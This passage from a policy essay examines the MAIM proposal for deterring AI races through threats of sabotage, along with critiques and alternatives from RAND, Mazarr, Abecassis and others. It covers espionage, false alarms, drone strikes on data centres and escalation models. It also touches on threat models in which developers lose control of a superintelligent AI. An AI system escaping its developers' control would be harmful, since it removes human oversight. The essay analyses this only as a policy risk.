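Progress might also be too fast for intelligence agencies. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within minutes, hours or days, in which a lab could deploy a breakthrough, or lose control of it, before rivals knew what had happened. Agencies would also have many places to watch, since Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, each somewhat decentralised. He thinks spying is easier for China because American labs are lax about security, while Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate, even if many of them publish their models. Deterrence that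 depends on observation might therefore restrain the United States more than China.

Spying can also cause a crisis by itself. The access that lets a state monitor a rival's project also lets it steal the project's secrets and catch up, so the rival may not care which the spies intended. The rival also has a reason to feed the spies false information so that it appears further behind than it is.

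Rivals can still use compute to narrow their search, despite its faults as a proxy. A recursion needs so many chips that rivals can concentrate on the few labs that have enough. They would then know where a recursion could happen, but not whether one has begun.

Inspections would help with that, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of maiming attacks to make rivals accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to detect a recursion and cannot credibly threaten to respond to one it cannot detect. He thinks a state could get around this by threatening assets that it can already find but that have no clear link to dangerous AI, until the rival admits inspectors. But he knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

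The reasoning is not completely circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues start from espionage. They think one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A state with patchy intelligence could make a rough threat, use it to obtain limited inspections, and then make a more exact threat. This requires the rival's security to stay poor and both sides to survive the mistakes that patchy intelligence produces.

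Arnold imagines one such mistake, in which Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares sabotage, when Beijing only wants a national cloud service. An illustration with invented figures shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose that 2% of suspect projects are real recursions, and that monitoring catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 suspect projects there are 20 recursions, and 18 of them raise an alarm. The other 980 projects raise 49 false alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine is

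18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%,

and two recursions go unnoticed. The share is low mainly because real recursions are rare in this example. If they made up 10% of suspect projects, two thirds of the alarms would be genuine.

Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real from 27% to about 87%, but it would miss about four of the 20 recursions instead of two. The escalation ladder allows such checks, since a state can respond to an alarm with closer spying before it attacks anything. But checks take time, and they are not independent if the same deception fools both.

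### The comparison with MAD

Nuclear deterrence has an easier task. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and compare each with MAIM:

| Feature | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch | No single AI advance is an obvious trigger |
| Visibility | The victim sees the missiles coming | States may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge an AI's abilities |
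| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Reliable response | The attacker cannot intercept the retaliation | A maiming attack may fail, or the owner may rebuild elsewhere |
| Control | Warheads do not launch themselves | People may lose control of advanced AI |
| Shared understanding | Each side knows that the other can retaliate | Governments do not yet operate on MAIM's principles |

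They judge that MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies the standards of retaliation to MAIM, which relies on pre-emption and so doesn't require an arsenal that can survive a first strike. A state can also fear sabotage of its project without knowing who would carry it out.

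This removes the need for surviving forces and much of the need for attribution, but it makes visibility more important. A country that acts first has to interpret the evidence, while one under nuclear attack has little doubt that something has happened. Attribution still has some value, because Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A state that blames a disappointing training run on a software bug receives no such warning, and *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage.

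In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, Khoja conceded that limited visibility and doubts about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than MAD. He did not think either problem was pressing while AI companies had terrible security and there were few frontier data centres.

### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Abecassis points out that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects AI chips to be a harder target, because they may be of different makes and spread across several sites under different operators, who could turn off the power when they noticed an attack. If an attacker destroyed 11% of the chips in a cluster and training slowed in proportion, a 100-day run would take about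 112 days.

Corrupting the training process could do more damage than breaking machines. But developers track a model's performance closely as it trains, and they can go back to the last good version. Abecassis accepts that they might not notice the damage immediately, and the longer they take, the more work they lose. He still expects the sabotage to cause a delay rather than a permanent failure, and a delay may not deter a state that believes world dominance is at stake.

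Abecassis found the same pattern in two tabletop exercises that simulate an AI race, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed the projects, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. This evidence is thin because it comes from one person's experience of two games. He does not say how many sessions he saw, and he himself calls the sample limited. The result of a simulated attack also depends on what the organisers and players believe about sabotage.

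Attacks in 2026 provide better evidence about physical damage. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the very largest. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

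Recovery was slow. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In mid-September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

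A few drones put large sites out of action for more than six months, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that data centres above ground are easy to disable. The customers' recovery supports Abecassis's point that work can move elsewhere. Moving would be harder for a frontier AI project than for an ordinary business, because the project needs an enormous number of connected chips and few clusters that large are idle. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, stresses in Haranas's article how scarce computing capacity already is. Copies of a model's weights are of limited use to a developer that has nowhere to continue training.

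The attacks are weaker evidence about a conflict between great powers. During a war, Iran hit commercial sites in two small neighbouring states without nuclear weapons. To stop an American or Chinese project, an attacker might have to reach several defended sites inside a nuclear power, and strike again whenever the work moved. The owner could also prepare for the next attack. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Emirates are now considering underground data centres, the kind of hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to renounce.

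## The objection that sabotage threats would make war more likely

Even if rivals could detect and disable a dangerous project, the state building it might carry on regardless, and their threats might start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. A simple calculation shows what the racing state's choice depends on. Let V be its gain if the project succeeds, C its loss if rivals sabotage the project, H the cost of halting voluntarily, and p the chance that sabotage succeeds. On average, racing is worth (1 − p)V − pC and halting is worth −H. The threat deters the state only if racing is worth no more than halting, which requires

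p ≥ (V + H) / (V + C).

The figures below are illustrative, with V fixed at 10.

| Situation | C | H | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting costs nothing | 1 | 0 | 91% |
| Halting costs as much as being sabotaged | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The same, but successful sabotage brings a further punishment of 9 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| The rival races on after the state halts | 1 | 3 | Over 100%, so deterrence fails |
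| The state can switch to a slower project, worth 4, that rivals tolerate | 1 | −4 | 55% |

If a state would gain ten times as much from success as it would lose from sabotage, even a small chance of avoiding sabotage makes racing attractive. The chance that sabotage succeeds depends on more than the quality of the rival's weapons. If the rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project in time, a 90% chance of being willing to attack and a 90% chance of disabling it, sabotage has only a 73% chance of success. The threat of further punishment can make up for this, but the rival then has to threaten targets besides the AI project, such as ports or power stations, and attacking those would widen the conflict.

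A government that fears losing control of AI is easier to deter. A RAND model of the race includes both the benefits of moving first and risks such as an uncontrollable AI. Fear of such risks reduces V in the calculation above. If V fell from 10 to 2 and the government lost nothing by halting, sabotage would need only a 67% chance of success to deter it.

### RAND's critique

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) for RAND, an American research organisation that studies defence policy, in the month the proposal appeared. They argued that halting is as bad for a state as suffering a maiming attack, because it loses its programme either way. The state might as well race, since the attack could fail.

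Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still steer such a state towards less dangerous methods. In the table, a tolerated alternative worth 4 lowers the required chance of success to 55% without added punishment. This answers the point about halting well, provided rivals can tell the tolerated project from the forbidden one and the slower project does not itself lead to dominance.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the group's other objections. He does not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But an attacker might need hundreds of strikes only to destroy a country's whole AI industry, and just a few to interrupt one recursion, if the project could not quickly move elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states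 could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would hinder a project that still needed more chips, but it would do little against one that already had enough.

Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had come, each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". He and his colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

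Time pressure makes this worse. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. The racing state therefore has a reason to hurry, and its rival has a reason to attack before it is sure an attack is necessary. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a related danger: in a winner-takes-all race, each side is tempted to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other can deploy one. A threat of sabotage could add to that haste and so increase the risk of losing control of AI, which MAIM is meant to reduce. The threat would probably hurry a state that thinks it can finish before anyone responds, and steer a state that doesn't towards safer methods.

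### Threatening the saboteur

A state can also use threats to protect its own AI project, as in the American strategy of massive retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney describe. China would then have to decide whether stopping American superintelligence was worth a war, and the United States would have to decide the same about finishing it.

Suppose China is deciding whether to sabotage an American AI project, and regards an American monopoly and a war with the United States as equally bad. An attack makes sense only if it is more likely to avert a monopoly than to cause a war. If an attack would work 80% of the time, but only 27% of alarms are genuine (as in the earlier example), it averts a monopoly about 22% of the time. China should attack only if it puts the chance of war below about 22%. A promise of retaliation raises the chance of war, while covert sabotage lowers it but is also less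 likely to stop the project.

Both governments might refuse to give way. Delaney estimates a 25% chance that Chinese attacks would make the United States back down. His figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the attacks would cause a long delay but the United States would not back down. Some of those confrontations would end without a war. Still, his figures imply two of them for every three cases in which MAIM works, which is a serious drawback for a policy meant to preserve peace.

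The threat of retaliation protects a hold-out state much less if it has neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally, which gives it more reason to seek one or the other before it builds advanced AI.

### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state seeking total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power. They suggest that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. They accept that most people do not yet see it that way, but they expect norms to adapt. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

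Deterrence is coercive even when its purpose is defensive, so the dispute is about when that coercion is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja have a strong case for threatening sabotage against a government that openly seeks the power to subjugate others, but a weaker one if the government is building similar AI for medicine or commerce, or because it fears its rival will build it first. Two governments could each describe their own project as defensive and the other's as a bid for dominance.

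The risk of losing control of an AI is a better justification for threats, because it does not depend on hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even the allies of a government that started a recursion would have grounds for grave concern. A state that never signed a treaty has broken no promise by building AI, so others would have to justify their threats by the danger of the project, which they may be unable to prove.

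Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder makes such unstructured pre-emption less likely, because a government that found hackers in a data centre could recognise the intrusion as an early warning and negotiate.

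The reply is convincing about espionage and suspicion, which already exist, but a declared policy of sabotage could add new dangers. Armed forces would prepare attack plans, and officials might be quicker to interpret a fire or a failed training run as enemy action. A leader who had publicly announced a red line would find it harder to ignore a doubtful violation. An escalation ladder reduces some of these risks, but only if both sides understand it and believe they have time to escalate one step at a time.

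### How tempted states would be to attack

Organising sabotage threats could make war less likely if states would attack anyway, but it could create a new danger if they would otherwise hold back. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined how tempted states would be to attack, considering three scenarios for preventive war over AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judged war unlikely, but more likely to come from a state preserving a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

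RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, with the same main findings. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes RAND's four main variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what its downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever comes first. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, because a state that is behind can expect to catch up.

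These findings weaken both the fear that a race would lead to war by default and Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that states will not sit by while a rival seeks a monopoly. They are less informative about covert sabotage, which a government might well attempt when it would not start a war. They also suggest that a country that already had AGI might attack a hold-out that was catching up, in order to remain the only country with AGI. MAIM's account of weaker states restraining a leader tends to obscure this danger.

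RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race toward artificial general intelligence") is less definite. Uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is. Vague red lines could therefore make an attack more or less likely.

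*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it favoured more aggressive responses. Those responses would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, during which officials might catch a false alarm.

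In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, players represent governments and technology companies. Players representing governments sometimes take military action to stop the leader when they think they are falling behind, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable. Burdette and Demelash thought an attack to prevent a monopoly was the less likely kind of attack, but players of the game find it plausible. However, players do not face the consequences of a real war, and the organisers choose how powerful AI becomes.

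Clark infers from the RAND study that convincing leaders AI could transform the world may make them more willing to attack. MAIM has the same problem because it relies on leaders understanding the danger, and leaders who understand it have more reason both to race and to strike.

Preventive strikes are now part of the policy debate in Washington. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) includes military strikes on Chinese data centres among the extreme options if China made a surprise breakthrough. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the idea as widely criticised and reckless. The CNAS report is not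 government policy, and it argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Leaders who shared that view would have less reason to race or attack.

### Unmanaged race or mutual restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a race in which states sabotage each other without agreed limits. Clear escalation ladders and better information look like improvements on that race. Mazarr compares MAIM with a world in which the great powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which makes MAIM look needlessly provocative. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the powers would keep such promises.

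RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some reason for doubt. It models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in the model, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes strengthens the incentives to compete, even though repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later.

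The model gives more support to the prediction that states will sabotage each other than to the hope that they will be deterred. If MAIM succeeded, both sides would hold back and few attacks would take place. In the model's equilibrium, however, states do sabotage each other, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the model's assumptions are right, leaving states to follow their incentives would not produce the calm that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

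The deterrence calculation also shows why restraint has to be mutual. If a state halts while its rival continues, it may end up worse off than if it had been sabotaged, so threatening only its project will not deter it. If the rival halts too, the state may gain from halting, because it no longer has to fear the rival's superintelligence. If this security is worth 2, so that H is −2, the required chance of successful sabotage falls from 91% to 73%, which the rival with three 90% chances can just achieve. A promise of restraint can therefore make a threat more effective, as long as the state believes the promise.

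CNAS notes that American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Governments could use such a channel for either approach, explaining their escalation ladders or exchanging promises not to attack. It would not reassure them about a hold-out that is not part of the talks.

### Protecting projects or drawing earlier lines

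Mazarr bases his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Scientific discoveries would still need testing and new products would still need factories, so no country would gain complete control in a single moment. He sees a greater danger in a growing series of separate threats, such as AI-designed pathogens, cyberattacks and failures of control. Sabotaging another country's data centres would not remedy most of these.

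Under his strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Washington would improve its intelligence on AI, including on signs of misuse and loss of control, and would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make American AI projects and society more resilient by dispersing, concealing and defending data centres and by protecting essential services. An attacker could not then expect to disable American AI or escape retaliation.

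Mazarr's proposal to protect AI projects directly contradicts MAIM, since Hendrycks and colleagues want those projects to remain visible and vulnerable. Both appeal to the Cold War, but Mazarr in effect treats data centres like missile submarines, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat them more like missile defences, because a protected project might let its owner escape retaliation. Mazarr's comparison is better if AI brings only gradual advantages, but if an intelligence recursion could quickly give one country a strategic monopoly, hardening would protect the project its rivals most feared.

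In the passages that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash's study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that a few vulnerable sites do not tempt an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. Protection reduces the benefit of attacking, but it also reduces the fear of sabotage that is supposed to restrain the racing state. The transition to protected sites would be particularly dangerous, because a rival might attack before the protection was finished.

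Under Resilient Equilibrium, other states would watch a hold-out, keep up with its AI and prepare for the harm it might cause, but would not threaten to disable its project. This avoids a war over a data centre whose purpose is unclear, but does little to stop a reckless government from losing control of a superintelligence. It also fits poorly with a treaty limiting AI, since signatories could not easily obey the limits and keep pace with a state that ignored them.

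RAND's other alternative emphasizes surviving the transition more. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing, AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. The United States could begin this work without China's consent, which would help if a hold-out refused to negotiate. But the hold-out could continue its project, and military preparations would give little protection if the main danger were an AI that its own developers could not control.

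In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis proposes keeping the threat of sabotage but drawing the red line earlier, at chip fabrication and large data centres, before a recursion could begin. Factories and data centres take years to build, so rivals would have time to negotiate and to try again if sabotage failed. If each of three independent attempts had a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 94%. That would be enough to deter the hold-out if it lost nothing by halting.

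However, a hold-out would give up more by halting at this earlier line, because it would also lose the ordinary benefits of large-scale AI. With H at 1, the required chance returns to 100%, unless others add punishment or offer something in return, such as access to AI services. The charge of coercion also becomes harder to answer, since the threat would cover facilities that the United States and China already have. A hold-out would have more reason to comply if the states threatening it accepted the same limits and admitted inspectors to their own sites.
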